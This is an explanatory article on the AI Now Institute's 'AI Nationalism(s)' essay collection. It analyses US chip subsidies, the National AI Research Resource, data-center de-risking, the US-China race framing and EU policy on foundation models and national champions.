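# AI Now Institute's "AI Nationalism(s)" report on national industrial policy for AI

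## What the report is and what it argues

The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* is a collection of seven essays on how governments support artificial intelligence (AI) as a national industry. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive directors, edited it and published it in March 2024. The essays cover the United States, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *AI Nationalism(s)* argues, in much the same way for each place, that governments justify support for AI by pointing to a race between states, above all between the United States and China, and that this support mostly strengthens large technology firms, which are chiefly American.

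Two terms recur. *AI industrial policy* means government spending, investment and regulation meant to shape, and usually promote, a country's AI industry. *AI nationalism* means treating AI capability as a national asset that a country builds up in competition with others.

### The AI Now Institute and its agenda

AI Now is an American policy research institute. It mainly studies the concentration of power in the technology industry, by which it means a few large firms' control over AI's inputs, direction and profits. In the 2021 paper *Democratize AI?*, it and another research institute, Data & Society, criticized the plan for a National AI Research Resource, a public program to give researchers computing power and data. Kak and Myers West still cite the paper in 2024 for its objection that such a program would pay the same cloud companies whose dominance its backers wanted to reduce. In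 2023 Jai Vipra and Myers West wrote *Computational Power and AI* for the institute, on market concentration in *compute*, meaning the chips, data centers and cloud services that developers need to train and run AI models.

After the collection, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) extended the argument from markets to politics in *Artificial Power*. They observed that the newcomers of 2023 had made little difference, since the leading firms two years later were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two younger companies that depend on larger ones: OpenAI, which Microsoft backs, and Anthropic, which Amazon and Google back.

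The AI Now Institute writes openly as an advocate. When it announced the project that became *AI Nationalism(s)*, it hoped to help civil society "redirect or subvert" how governments approached AI. It conceded in the same announcement that there was so far "more noise than action", with fairly low levels of investment. That had changed by the time of *Artificial Power*. Its first chapter, *AI's False Gods* (2025), describes direct investment, subsidies and export controls on behalf of American AI firms.

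### What the collection covers

Susannah Glickman opens with a history of American policy on semiconductors and computing. Kak and Myers West then cover US policy from 2019 to 2023. Max von Thun writes on the European Union, Jyoti Panday and Mila T Samdub on India, Matt Davies on the United Kingdom, Sandra Makumbirofa on South Africa and Islam Al Khatib on the UAE.

Kak's executive summary for the AI Now Institute defines industrial policy as much more than subsidies and tax credits. She includes ventures that mix public and private resources, the opening of government data to companies, and competition law. She adds that weak regulation often accompanies these measures and serves the same ends. Kak has good reason to define the term broadly. Glickman argues that the American legend of the lone technology genius has hidden decades of state support from both parties, and a narrow definition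 would help keep it hidden. But a definition this broad excludes few government decisions. If enforcing antitrust law and declining to enforce it are both industrial policy, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that industrial policy favors large firms.

*AI Nationalism(s)* also covers policies that aren't labeled as AI policy. It treats AI as a *stack*, or layers of inputs, which the executive summary lists as compute, data, models and labor. (The chapter on current US policy lists research and development instead of models.) A narrower survey would have missed one of the largest AI policies, the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Its promoters listed AI among many industries that would benefit, and AI moved toward the top of the list only because of the demand for chips after ChatGPT.

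### How support for AI could entrench large firms

The report's central charge is *entrenchment*, meaning that public money or weak rules strengthen firms that already dominate a market. The argument starts around 2012, when, by the AI Now Institute's account, it became clear that developers could make models much better simply by feeding more data and compute to existing algorithms. The large technology companies had plenty of both and moved quickly to hire the people who knew how to use them.

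*The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (Aaronson, 2024), a study by a trade scholar at George Washington University, cites the US Federal Trade Commission as saying that only about 20 firms have the cloud infrastructure, computing power, capital and data to create large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A government that wants to support AI therefore ends up buying from these firms or their suppliers. It can rent cloud services from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or build its own computing center, but then it still has to buy chips, a market Nvidia dominates. For this reason, Kak doubts that "democratizing" AI through public compute is the right goal.

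Even if a public program gave university researchers and small companies access to powerful machines, the large firms would still decide what gets built, because everyone else would be using their tools and working toward their idea of progress. Kak and Myers West write that adding more participants on these terms "does little to contest their dominance". Their evidence is a shift in the US government's research plans. The 2016 federal strategy named narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, as the area most ready for advances. The 2023 strategy explicitly prioritized "scalable general-purpose AI", which the large firms were selling by then.

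The claim about scale was challenged in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched leading American ones with far fewer resources. The AI Now Institute answers that people will use AI more as it gets cheaper, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who expected "exponentially more demand". This is a reasonable answer about sales of cloud services, but it is less relevant to who can build a model.

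A deeper problem with the claim about public money is that the sums are small. The US government spent an estimated $3.1 billion on AI research and development in 2024, according to *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025). The private Stargate venture, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, planned to put $500 billion into data centers. That figure covers several years, but the gap is still very large. Kak and Myers West use such gaps to show that public programs cannot compete with industry. But if public spending is too small to threaten the large firms, it is also too small to explain much of their dominance. The argument is stronger for the other items in that broad definition (lenient rules, government contracts, and federal land for data centers), because a favorable rule can be worth more to a company than a research grant.

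### De-risking

The collection calls much of this support *de-risking*, after the economist Daniela Gabor's phrase "the derisking state". The state takes on risk so that private investors will fund a sector, and the investors collect the returns. For example, a company may want to build a data center but fear that it will find too few customers. If the government guarantees the loan or promises to rent part of the building for ten years, banks will lend cheaply and the company can build. The company keeps any profit, but taxpayers carry much of the loss if too few customers come.

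Glickman finds an early version of this approach in the Small Business Innovation Research program, which reduced the risk for American venture capitalists and gave them a say in which companies received government funds. The Biden administration was open about the approach. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in April 2023 that modern industrial strategy was about "crowding in private investment—not replacing it".

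*The Big AI State* (Chen 2026), a policy brief for Data & Society, argues that the Trump administration has done more than deregulate technology, contrary to the common view. The administration has weakened environmental and permitting rules and is trying to block state and local AI laws. But it also reduces investors' risk in data centers and power supply, opens new markets for AI infrastructure aligned with the United States, and buys shares in important firms along the AI supply chain. Because the government collects part of the gains from companies it partly owns, the public gets something in return for the risk it bears. Ownership also gives the government a financial reason to keep those companies dominant.

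### A test for public support

Kak and Myers West end their chapter for the AI Now Institute with a two-part test for industrial policy. The industry must yield benefits that serve the national interest, and those benefits must depend on state support. This is close to Sullivan's own definition of industrial strategy, which picks out sectors that matter for growth and security and where private industry "on its own isn't poised to make the investments needed". Kak and Myers West conclude that US policy fails both parts. They find it far from clear that the technology industry lacks the money to proceed alone, and they see AI development as working against the administration's stated aims for workers, the middle class and the climate.

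In the collection, Kak found "no persuasive or cohesive articulation" of a social purpose for AI that would justify spending taxpayers' money, only loose assertions about productivity, medicine and climate science. She wanted concrete answers to questions such as whether a school district should buy educational software or provide more school lunches. A year later, the AI Now Institute still called AI's benefits "overstated and underproven".

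Kak's claim was that governments had not explained what the public would get for its money. The later claim is about the technology itself, and good results in medicine or science could overturn it. If trials showed that an AI system diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors do, that would be a concrete benefit in one of the fields where Kak had found only assertion. It would not settle the school district's question of what else the money could buy.

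Proof of benefit meets only the first half of the test. The second half is whether the benefit would have come without public money. A company such as Microsoft can afford to develop a diagnostic system by itself. If it will do so, the government has no reason to subsidize the product, however welcome it is. To pass the second half, a government would have to point to something the market leaves undone, such as tools for a disease with few paying patients or access for clinics that cannot afford the product. Scientific research may be another candidate. If AI speeds up the early stages of a project, such as forming hypotheses, the bottleneck may move to later stages such as testing and checking, and public money might then add more in laboratories and clinical trials than in data centers.

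But some of AI Now's allies imply that the industry could not manage alone. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), an advocacy report, attributes the data center boom to political decisions on subsidies, taxes, infrastructure and regulation rather than to a free market. The AI Now Institute itself wrote in 2025 about firms seeking public investment to reduce the risk of their expansion. If the boom depends on the state, then private money is not enough, at least at the present scale, and the second half of the test is closer to a pass than Kak and Myers West allowed. One possible reply is that only the state could bring about so many data centers, but the gains in medicine and science need far fewer. That may well be true, but it needs evidence about how benefits grow with scale.

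### The race framing and the case for it

Governments defend AI budgets by talking about a race more often than by citing studies of diagnosis. Kak, writing for the AI Now Institute, objects to this *race framing*, the description of AI development as a contest between states that a country must not lose. It has won support for public investment from both American parties, but it has also given companies an argument against regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, the argument has been used in Congress against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The framing also presents large firms as security assets that the state should protect rather than restrain. In 2025, for instance, Google was preparing to argue in its antitrust case that a breakup would harm national security.

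Independent work supports part of this. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they described AI in ways that made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. Her material shows what senators heard, but not whether it changed what they did.

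Finally, Kak objects that focusing on two rival countries leaves out the rest. Some, like the UAE, deal with both sides. Others have aims that have little to do with the rivalry, such as economic development or AI in their own languages.

Framing AI as a race with China does not always suit the industry. American limits on chip exports, which officials justify by the same rivalry, have cut American hardware companies off from a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. The AI Now Institute calls the race a double-edged sword for some firms. It suggests that officials have their own reasons for believing in the race.

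Those reasons are serious. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its 2021 final report that without action the country "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes this warning in order to criticize it. The commission also complained that commercial agendas were dictating the future of AI and that fewer organizations were pursuing fewer lines of research. It understandably recommended more public investment, since companies that answer to shareholders may neglect work that a country needs.

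Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT, the idea spread in Washington that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might be close, might arrive suddenly, and might give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If so, some extra profit for Microsoft matters little by comparison, because a later government can tax or break up a company that has grown too strong but cannot undo a rival's permanent lead. The Trump administration drew this conclusion in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to the news report *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*. Myers West replied in AI Magazine (2025) that the plan "was written by and for tech billionaires".

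The security argument is also the best answer to the second half of the two-part test. Patients and hospitals pay for a diagnosis, but nobody pays a company to improve the nation's military position, so companies will probably do too little to improve it without government support. But the argument does not settle what form that support should take. A government could want to stay ahead of China and still attach conditions to its subsidies, own some of its compute, or enforce antitrust law. The need for speed counts against these measures only if they would slow the leading firms enough to endanger that lead, which depends on how close behind China is.

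### No chapter on China, and Aaronson's objection from trade

None of the seven chapters in "AI Nationalism(s)" is about China, so the collection has little to offer on whether talk of a race is true. It can show who gains from such talk, but that doesn't prove the talk false, since a claim that is convenient for Google can still be true.

A chapter on China would have tested the entrenchment argument too. Aaronson recounts that the Chinese government began a crackdown on its technology giants in 2020. It warned 27 internet companies over unfair competition, fined some of them and stopped some of the largest share offerings and mergers. By 2022 growth had slowed, and President Xi Jinping promised the platforms support instead. Aaronson cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who concluded that the crackdown had crippled the firms China was counting on to catch up with the United States.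 China confronted concentrated power and then backed away, so critics of American policy would need to explain why their own program would go better.

The essays do not share a method. Glickman writes history, and most of the others survey policy in one country, each with different questions and sources. The collection also does not estimate how concentrated the AI industry would be if governments had stayed out, which makes its causal thesis harder to assess. The large firms were dominant before the government funding arrived and have grown since, but that alone does not show how much the funding contributed to their growth.

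Aaronson also criticizes AI nationalism, but because of its effects on trade. She applies the term only to policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not officials intend it, so ordinary support for a domestic industry does not count. Public computing for researchers, a main target for Kak and Myers West, therefore troubles her only if it shuts out foreigners. Her prime example is export controls, which she compares to whack-a-mole because each fix is temporary. Her 2025 article suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital may amount to a "beggar thy neighbour" policy, one that benefits a country at the expense of others.

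Aaronson, who does not share the institute's premises, finds that AI nationalist policies appear to help the countries with the largest and most established technology firms. This lends the institute some support, though a gain for the United States is not quite the same as a gain for Amazon. Her evidence is also limited. She calls her cases "selective, descriptive and incomplete", and she reports that economists disagree on whether protection helps or hurts innovation.

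The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Aaronson wants more competitors, including foreign ones, and wants governments to negotiate rules on data together, for example at the World Trade Organization. Kak and Myers West are not sure that the public needs more AI from more companies.

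## The United States: chip subsidies and public computing for researchers

The US government has paid for chips and AI since the early Cold War, mostly out of the defense budget. Glickman (2024), in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, the first chapter of the collection, traces that funding up to the CHIPS Act. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, opened an office for information processing, and its grants turned AI from a few small projects into a recognized field. Until recently the federal government paid for most AI research, and it kept areas such as speech recognition going when companies saw no quick profit in them. Chips mattered to the Pentagon because it hoped to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army with better technology. In the 1980s the rival was Japan, and Congress approved a large computing program in 1983 after hearing about Japanese plans for AI. Robert Cooper,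 who then ran DARPA, later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly". According to Glickman, he had come back from a visit to Japan thinking that the Japanese were far behind. Cooper was promoting a race he did not believe in, although it doesn't follow that today's officials are doing the same.

Defense spending fell after the Vietnam War, Glickman writes, and many engineers lost their jobs. They wanted federal support for small technology companies, as did venture capitalists, who buy shares in such companies early in the hope of a large return. The Small Business Innovation Research program provided it. The government paid for and supervised the first two phases of a startup's development, and venture capitalists invested in the third. This lowered their risk, because the government had already done the early development and evaluation, and shortened their wait for a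 payout. Glickman sees the CHIPS Act as "continuous with older forms of US industrial policy", although many people hailed it as a comeback. Her history fits the entrenchment argument less well. Large electronics companies opposed the small-business program, which helped startups survive, so American industrial policy has sometimes helped newcomers against the wishes of established firms. Microsoft and Intel owed more to lax antitrust enforcement in the 1990s and early 2000s.

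### The CHIPS Act and the Arizona plants

In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, Kak and Myers West credit the Biden administration with separating the national interest from the interests of the largest American companies. In his 2023 speech, Sullivan avoided the language of *national champions*, domestic firms that a government favors so they can compete with foreign rivals. He put workers, small businesses and the public first. Kak and Myers West argue that this attitude never reached the administration's AI programs, and they focus on the CHIPS Act and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

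President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. The pandemic had shown how easily the supply of chips could fail, and officials linked the shortages to rising prices. They were also worried about China, and Biden called semiconductors "the ground zero of our tech competition with China". Much of the worry was about Taiwan, which China claims as its own, because the Taiwanese company TSMC was the only one able to make the most advanced chips. TSMC announced a $40 billion plan for two plants in Phoenix, Arizona, and the early publicity was about chips for Apple's iPhones and MacBooks.

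Kak and Myers West write that TSMC then responded to the boom that followed ChatGPT by adding $3.5 billion to the project and switching to a more advanced type of chip, but the dates in their notes don't support this. TSMC announced the better chips on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the extra money came in February 2023, before the surge in demand that they place in the spring. AI became a reason for the plants after TSMC had planned them. This fits Glickman's point elsewhere in the collection that grand promises about AI often provide cover for spending on ordinary improvements in chips.

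Companies that take CHIPS Act money must pay construction workers the prevailing local wage, guarantee affordable child care for the people who build and run the plants, and show that they are investing in workers and the surrounding community. Union leaders supported the law. Chris Shelton, president of a communications workers' union, expected to organize thousands more workers in chip factories.

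The factory projects have gone less smoothly in practice. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, complained that the United States lacked manufacturing talent, and he praised Taiwanese engineers who would get out of bed when called at night. Workers at TSMC's Phoenix site alleged safety violations. A pipefitters' union petitioned against fast-track visas for Taiwanese workers and accused the company of inventing a skills shortage to hire cheaper labor. In Syracuse, New York, a local newspaper found that the "50,000 good-paying jobs" a plant by the chipmaker Micron would supposedly create included low-paid and temporary work.

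Even so, the government kept the conditions that TSMC had complained about. The company had almost no competition in advanced chips, but it wanted American money, so the government could ask for something in return. This is evidence that governments can attach obligations to subsidies even when the firm is powerful, although the disputes in Phoenix show that someone still has to enforce them.

Kak and Myers West also doubt that the plants would make the supply of chips secure. Before a chip can be used, it must go through *packaging*, which encloses it and connects it so that it can go into a device. In September 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that TSMC would send all of its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for this step. A blockade of Taiwan would then cut off American-made chips as well. That was still the plan when the collection appeared in early 2024, and it is a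 strong objection to the plants as they stood, but packaging plants in the United States would answer it. The objection also has little to do with entrenchment, since it concerns where companies make chips and not who profits from them.

### The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR involves much less money than the CHIPS Act, but it is a better test of the entrenchment argument because its backers explicitly wanted to narrow the gap between large companies and everyone else. Researchers at Stanford University first proposed it, and a federal task force published a full plan in January 2023. In the plan, the task force warned of an "access divide" that kept researchers outside rich technology companies from using AI on major social problems. It added that excluding these researchers also reduced the range of ideas.

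The plan would have cost $2.6 billion, including $2.25 billion for contracts with computing providers. The government would contract with at least six providers at a time, and each could receive up to $200 million over six years. For example, a biologist at a state university who wanted to train a model on images of cells could apply to NAIRR and receive a free allowance of computing time. She might use it on Amazon's machines, and the government would pay Amazon.

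The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research, already ran a portal called CloudBank, where scientists with approved projects could get cloud services. It offered four commercial providers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Kak and Myers West call this "a very limited vision for diversity".

"AI Nationalism(s)" gives too little weight to the cap on contracts. If each of the four CloudBank companies won one contract at the maximum, together they would receive $800 million, a little over a third of the money. To spend the rest, the government would need to award at least eight more contracts, all to other providers unless the same four could win again in later rounds.

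Kak and Myers West also compare the program's $2.6 billion with the $35 billion that Amazon had pledged for data centers in Virginia alone. The program's total was only about 7% of that pledge, too little to add much to Amazon's profits. Federal agencies spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022 alone, more than the whole plan. If NAIRR strengthened the cloud companies, it would probably do so by shaping students' habits. Students who learn to build models with one company's tools may keep using them when they go to work for an employer who pays full price.

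The full plan needed money from Congress. The CREATE AI Act, a bill that would have provided for it, had sponsors who relied more than the task force had on framing AI as a race. Without the bill, they warned, "American leadership in academic AI research could be forfeited". In the meantime, Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI created a smaller pilot. Researchers could apply to use existing government supercomputers and datasets, which involved no new payments to cloud companies. They could also apply for resources that companies and other organizations had donated, such as cloud computing credits or access to a model.

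Donors could reserve some of these gifts for researchers at certain types of institution or for certain types of work. Such a condition may be harmless or even helpful, for example if a company sets aside credits for small colleges that have no machines of their own. But a company could also offer credits only for projects that build new products on its model, which would leave nothing for a researcher who wanted to study the model's failures. In a public program, a public agency would normally decide who gets the resources. The pilot is therefore better evidence of corporate influence than the $2.25 billion, even though the companies were giving something away.

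### Renting or building

John Etchemendy, the codirector of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, helped draft the NAIRR proposal. In 2021 he rejected the alternative of having the government own the machines. He argued that the commercial cloud companies were doing the innovation and spending enormous sums to keep their equipment up to date, whereas a public supercomputer center would be "obsolete within a few years".

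Etchemendy is right that AI chips age quickly, so a public center needs a budget to replace them every few years, which legislatures are often bad at providing. But this does not establish that renting is cheaper over ten years, because chips age just as quickly in Amazon's data centers, and a government that rents pays for their replacements through its bill. Cloud companies do have an advantage, because they can spread the cost over many customers and move older chips to lighter work, but many academic projects do not need the newest chips.

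In January 2024 New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI, a university-led consortium that would build a computing center upstate. The state committed $275 million. The Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, and Tom Secunda, a cofounder of Bloomberg, added $125 million. Hochul's office gave much the same reason as the NAIRR task force had, that computing power was becoming concentrated in a few large companies and researchers were being left behind. Kak and Myers West note that this design gives New York its own infrastructure instead of a contract with an existing cloud company. India has also built a public facility for similar reasons.

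A center like this avoids relying on Amazon and Microsoft, though probably not Nvidia, and it does nothing to break up the market. Kak and Myers West criticize both Empire AI and NAIRR on this point, saying that their founders describe the harm of market concentration but take no measures against it. New York gave chip manufacturing a higher priority, having committed $5.5 billion to attract Micron's factory, twenty times what it put into Empire AI.

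### Federal policy since 2025

NAIRR has continued beyond the administration that started its pilot. In September 2026 the NSF set up an operations center for it, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The center is meant to give more researchers access to computing power and other resources, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. A month earlier the agency had announced a second program, for regional computing hubs, starting with 10 (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The NSF plans to partner with state and local governments on the program, and it wants students and teachers to benefit as well as researchers.

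These programs do not fit the entrenchment argument very well. Universities will run the national center, so a cloud company will not manage access to it, although researchers may still end up using a cloud company's machines, since a university can rent from Amazon as easily as a federal agency can. But the sums are tiny. A hundred million dollars over ten hubs averages at most $10 million each, a fortieth of what Empire AI started with.

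Companies have received much more. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan rejected "extraneous policy requirements" on projects that receive public funds, as Chen points out. It does not name the CHIPS Act's child care conditions, but they are the kind of requirement it describes. The AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM* quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying the plan would bring growth and opportunity "for everyone, everywhere". On conditions, at least, Kak and Myers West's criticism of Biden's policy applies better to Trump's, because Biden's officials asked for something in return for the money.

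The administration has also bought shares in companies. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion from CHIPS Act funds for 9.9% of Intel. A month earlier, the Pentagon spent $400 million on 15% of MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths, which go into the magnets in many electronic devices. The Pentagon also promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years and barred the company from buying back its own shares. Intel had to promise very little beyond continuing to supply chips to the Defense Department, and the government took no seats on its board. Chen considers this a wasted opportunity. A shareholder with a board seat could have pressed Intel on wages, investment or its treatment of unions.

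The government bought stakes in MP Materials, a mining company, and Intel, which no longer leads its field. TSMC makes more advanced chips, and Nvidia sells far more AI chips. Keeping Intel in business may even reduce entrenchment by giving buyers another supplier. But Intel's history supports an argument that Glickman and Kak make in a later op-ed with Myers West, that "the promotion of national monopolies does not necessarily lead to national competitiveness". About twenty years after lax antitrust enforcement helped Intel gain a near-monopoly, the company had fallen behind and the government was buying a share of it.

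The entrenchment argument is strongest for data centers. Chen describes executive orders that exempt many data center projects from environmental review, and others that open federal land to developers. Biden had begun opening federal land in his last days in office. The Energy Department has picked four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. The administration has also ordered officials to offer loans, grants, tax incentives and *offtake agreements*, in which the government commits to buying what a project produces. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend the CHIPS Act's tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

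The largest item in Chen's account is the exemption of computer equipment when the administration raised tariffs on imports. It cost the Treasury an estimated $19 billion in 2025 alone, about seven times the cost of the whole NAIRR plan. The exemption only left companies where they were before, but other industries had to pay the higher tariffs. The benefit grows with the amount of equipment a company buys, and the biggest buyers are the firms that already dominate the cloud. Five companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) put about $342 billion into AI and data centers in 2025.

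Given spending on that scale, Chen sees no shortage of private capital. He thinks the government is making returns more certain for investors who were willing to invest anyway. This supports Kak and Myers West's conclusion that AI fails the second half of their two-part test. Other critics disagree. The Nation (2026) described the industry's plans as needing financial backing on a scale only the US government could provide. Chen may be right about Microsoft's data centers, and The Nation about those of younger companies with less cash.

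Under an executive order of July 2025, the federal government also offers loans and insurance to foreign projects that buy American AI as a package, from chips to finished applications. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* notes that in February 2026 the State Department began testing a "concierge" service to speed up such exports to partner countries. A country that buys the whole package has less freedom to switch suppliers later, so this program could entrench American firms in foreign markets even if it does little to change competition at home.

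### Has a bailout begun?

In November 2025, Kak and Myers West argued in the AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* that the government was already bailing out the AI industry. They pointed to regulatory changes and public funds that would protect companies if private investors pulled back. Kak has made a similar point about the AI Action Plan. The institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here* quotes her as saying that the government was "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what".

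That same month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. Some weeks later David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats both remarks as early signs of a campaign for a bailout. The AI critic Gary Marcus noted that Sacks had spoken against state intervention only 18 days earlier, and in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* accused him of preparing the ground for a bailout.

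Sacks had a point about the economy. Chen cites an estimate that without investment in data centers and information processing, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. If AI investment collapsed, any administration would be under pressure to act.

"Bailout" is still a strong word for what had happened by then. It normally means rescuing a company that cannot pay its debts, and no large AI developer was in that position. The closest thing to a rescue was the stake in Intel. The Nation mentions a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers, but the borrower has to repay it. Exemptions from environmental review cost the Treasury nothing, though they may harm people who live nearby.

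Kak and Myers West's argument is stronger if it is about expectations. If banks believe the government will step in when data centers lose money, they will lend more and charge less interest, and companies will build more. The industry then benefits from the expectation of a rescue, even if none ever comes. Remarks like Friar's and Sacks's encourage this belief, even if neither meant to promise anything.

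But a real bailout might not entrench the largest firms. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have other profitable businesses and could probably survive a crash without help. They could also buy failed competitors cheaply. Companies that had borrowed heavily or depended on new investment every year, such as OpenAI, would be in the most danger, and saving them might leave more competitors in the market than letting them fail. Much would depend on the terms of the bailout. The federal government attached conditions to CHIPS Act money, but said in the AI Action Plan that it would prefer not to attach them.

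## The European Union and the United Kingdom: national champions and dependence on American firms

When the US government supports AI companies, it mostly supports American ones. European governments have a harder choice, because the largest firms in their markets are also American. They can build up rivals, restrain the American firms or invite them in, and they have done some of each.

Von Thun (2024), in *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, traces the EU's approach to a fear of being left behind. Only one European company, ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, ranks among the world's twenty largest technology firms. Many businesses and some governments concluded that Europe should regulate AI lightly so that strong European companies could grow. Von Thun argues that Europe need not choose between innovation and regulation, because strict safety rules can create the trust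 people need before they use AI widely, and tough antitrust enforcement can give European companies room to grow.

The argument about antitrust is the stronger of the two. A startup that sells through Microsoft's cloud does better if Microsoft cannot favor its own product. Von Thun does not supply the evidence needed to support the argument about trust, and ChatGPT attracted a huge audience before the EU had any rules for it.

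### The AI Act and foundation models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts strict requirements on others, such as deciding who can get credit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted it before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament then pushed to add rules for *foundation models*, the large models that companies adapt to many purposes. For example, a bank might use a model from the French startup Mistral to build a tool that screens loan applications. The draft already covered the bank's tool, but the Parliament wanted to give Mistral legal duties too.

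In June 2023 Siemens, Airbus, Renault, Heineken and other companies warned in an open letter that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". That November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules, reasoning that the danger lies in how people apply a model and not in the model itself. According to press reports that von Thun cites, Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha had lobbied the French and German governments heavily for this approach. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of Mistral's investors and advisers.

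The three governments had a point, since the risk of a general model is hard to judge without knowing how people will use it. But some faults are in the model itself, and a bank that rents it from Mistral cannot repair them. The Parliament and civil society groups did not back down, and the December 2023 deal included binding rules for foundation models, with heavier duties for the most powerful ones. President Emmanuel Macron warned that the EU would have to reevaluate the law if it drove away Europe's AI pioneers.

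Less than three months later, in February 2024, Microsoft took a minority stake in Mistral. Kak writes in her summary for the AI Now Institute that this partnership contradicted the claim that strict rules would hold back European competitors. Her conclusion is hasty, because a minority stake does not give Microsoft control, and a startup can take Microsoft's money and still compete with it. ASML has since invested in Mistral too. The better criticism is that France treated Mistral as a national asset but, as far as von Thun reports, asked for no commitment in return.

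### French and European subsidies

France started spending on AI early. Macron announced €1.5 billion in 2018, and his government added another €1.5 billion in 2021 and over €1 billion in 2023. The money went to research institutes, startups, training and public supercomputers, among other things, and the 2023 plan also sought €7 billion from private investors. French officials said they didn't want a few monopolies to decide who may innovate. Macron also wanted AI "champions", which von Thun finds somewhat paradoxical. The two aims are compatible if France only wants a counterweight to the American firms, but a French monopoly would treat its customers no better than an American one.

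Large national subsidies, or *state aid*, need the European Commission's approval. In December 2023 it allowed seven countries to give €1.2 billion to cloud computing projects by nineteen companies, including Deutsche Telekom, Siemens, Orange and SAP, an average of about €63 million per company. Several recipients were large and long established, but only European companies could take part, so the program does not fit the argument that public support mostly entrenches the American firms that dominate the cloud. Germany's €10 billion in subsidies for Intel fits that argument better.

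Von Thun worries that such deals will start a subsidy race within Europe. France and Germany accounted for nearly four-fifths of approved state aid, and smaller countries complain that they cannot keep up. He suggests more funding at the EU level, which member states have so far opposed.

More broadly, von Thun proposes using subsidies, taxes, public procurement, competition law and digital regulation together. Suppose the EU pays for a startup's computing time, but the startup then has to sell its model through a cloud company that promotes a model of its own. The subsidy achieves little unless competition law restrains the cloud company. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission ban unfair practices by firms it designates as "gatekeepers". But when von Thun wrote, the law did not list foundation models among the services it covers, and the Commission had not designated any dominant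 cloud provider. He accepts competitiveness as a goal but objects to letting powerful companies define it as weaker regulation.

### AI Now's second look at Europe

The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (October 2024), a collection of essays and interviews, is more skeptical than von Thun. Its opening chapter repeats the institute's doubts about AI's public benefits and cites the economist Paul Krugman's description of competitiveness as "a dangerous obsession".

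The most useful addition is a study of a sample of prominent European AI companies. In their early years, these companies had more varied backers than American startups do, including local billionaires, national development banks and industrial firms. Some also spread their computing across public machines and smaller cloud providers, although most of the clusters ran on Nvidia chips. This variety disappeared as the companies grew, because they needed the big American clouds to reach enough customers and run their models at scale. Mistral formed its partnership with Microsoft for this reason, and Silo AI offered its Nordic-language models through Google. The American chipmaker AMD then bought Silo AI.

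Aleph Alpha announced in 2024 that it would turn from training its own models to helping customers use AI. To explain the change, the AI Now Institute points to the rising cost of training and to capable free models such as Meta's. Less than a year earlier, Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules and Germany had fought for them, but the rules do not seem to have caused the change.

In the same collection, Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk show that the European Chips Act, unlike the American CHIPS Act, put no social or environmental conditions on its subsidies. Cecilia Rikap, another contributor, compares the Commission's plan to spend €3.3 billion on public AI computing by 2027 with the $4.7 billion that Microsoft promised to invest in Italy alone over two years. France's three rounds of funding total about as much as Microsoft's promised investment in Italy.

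### The case for more capital and fewer rules

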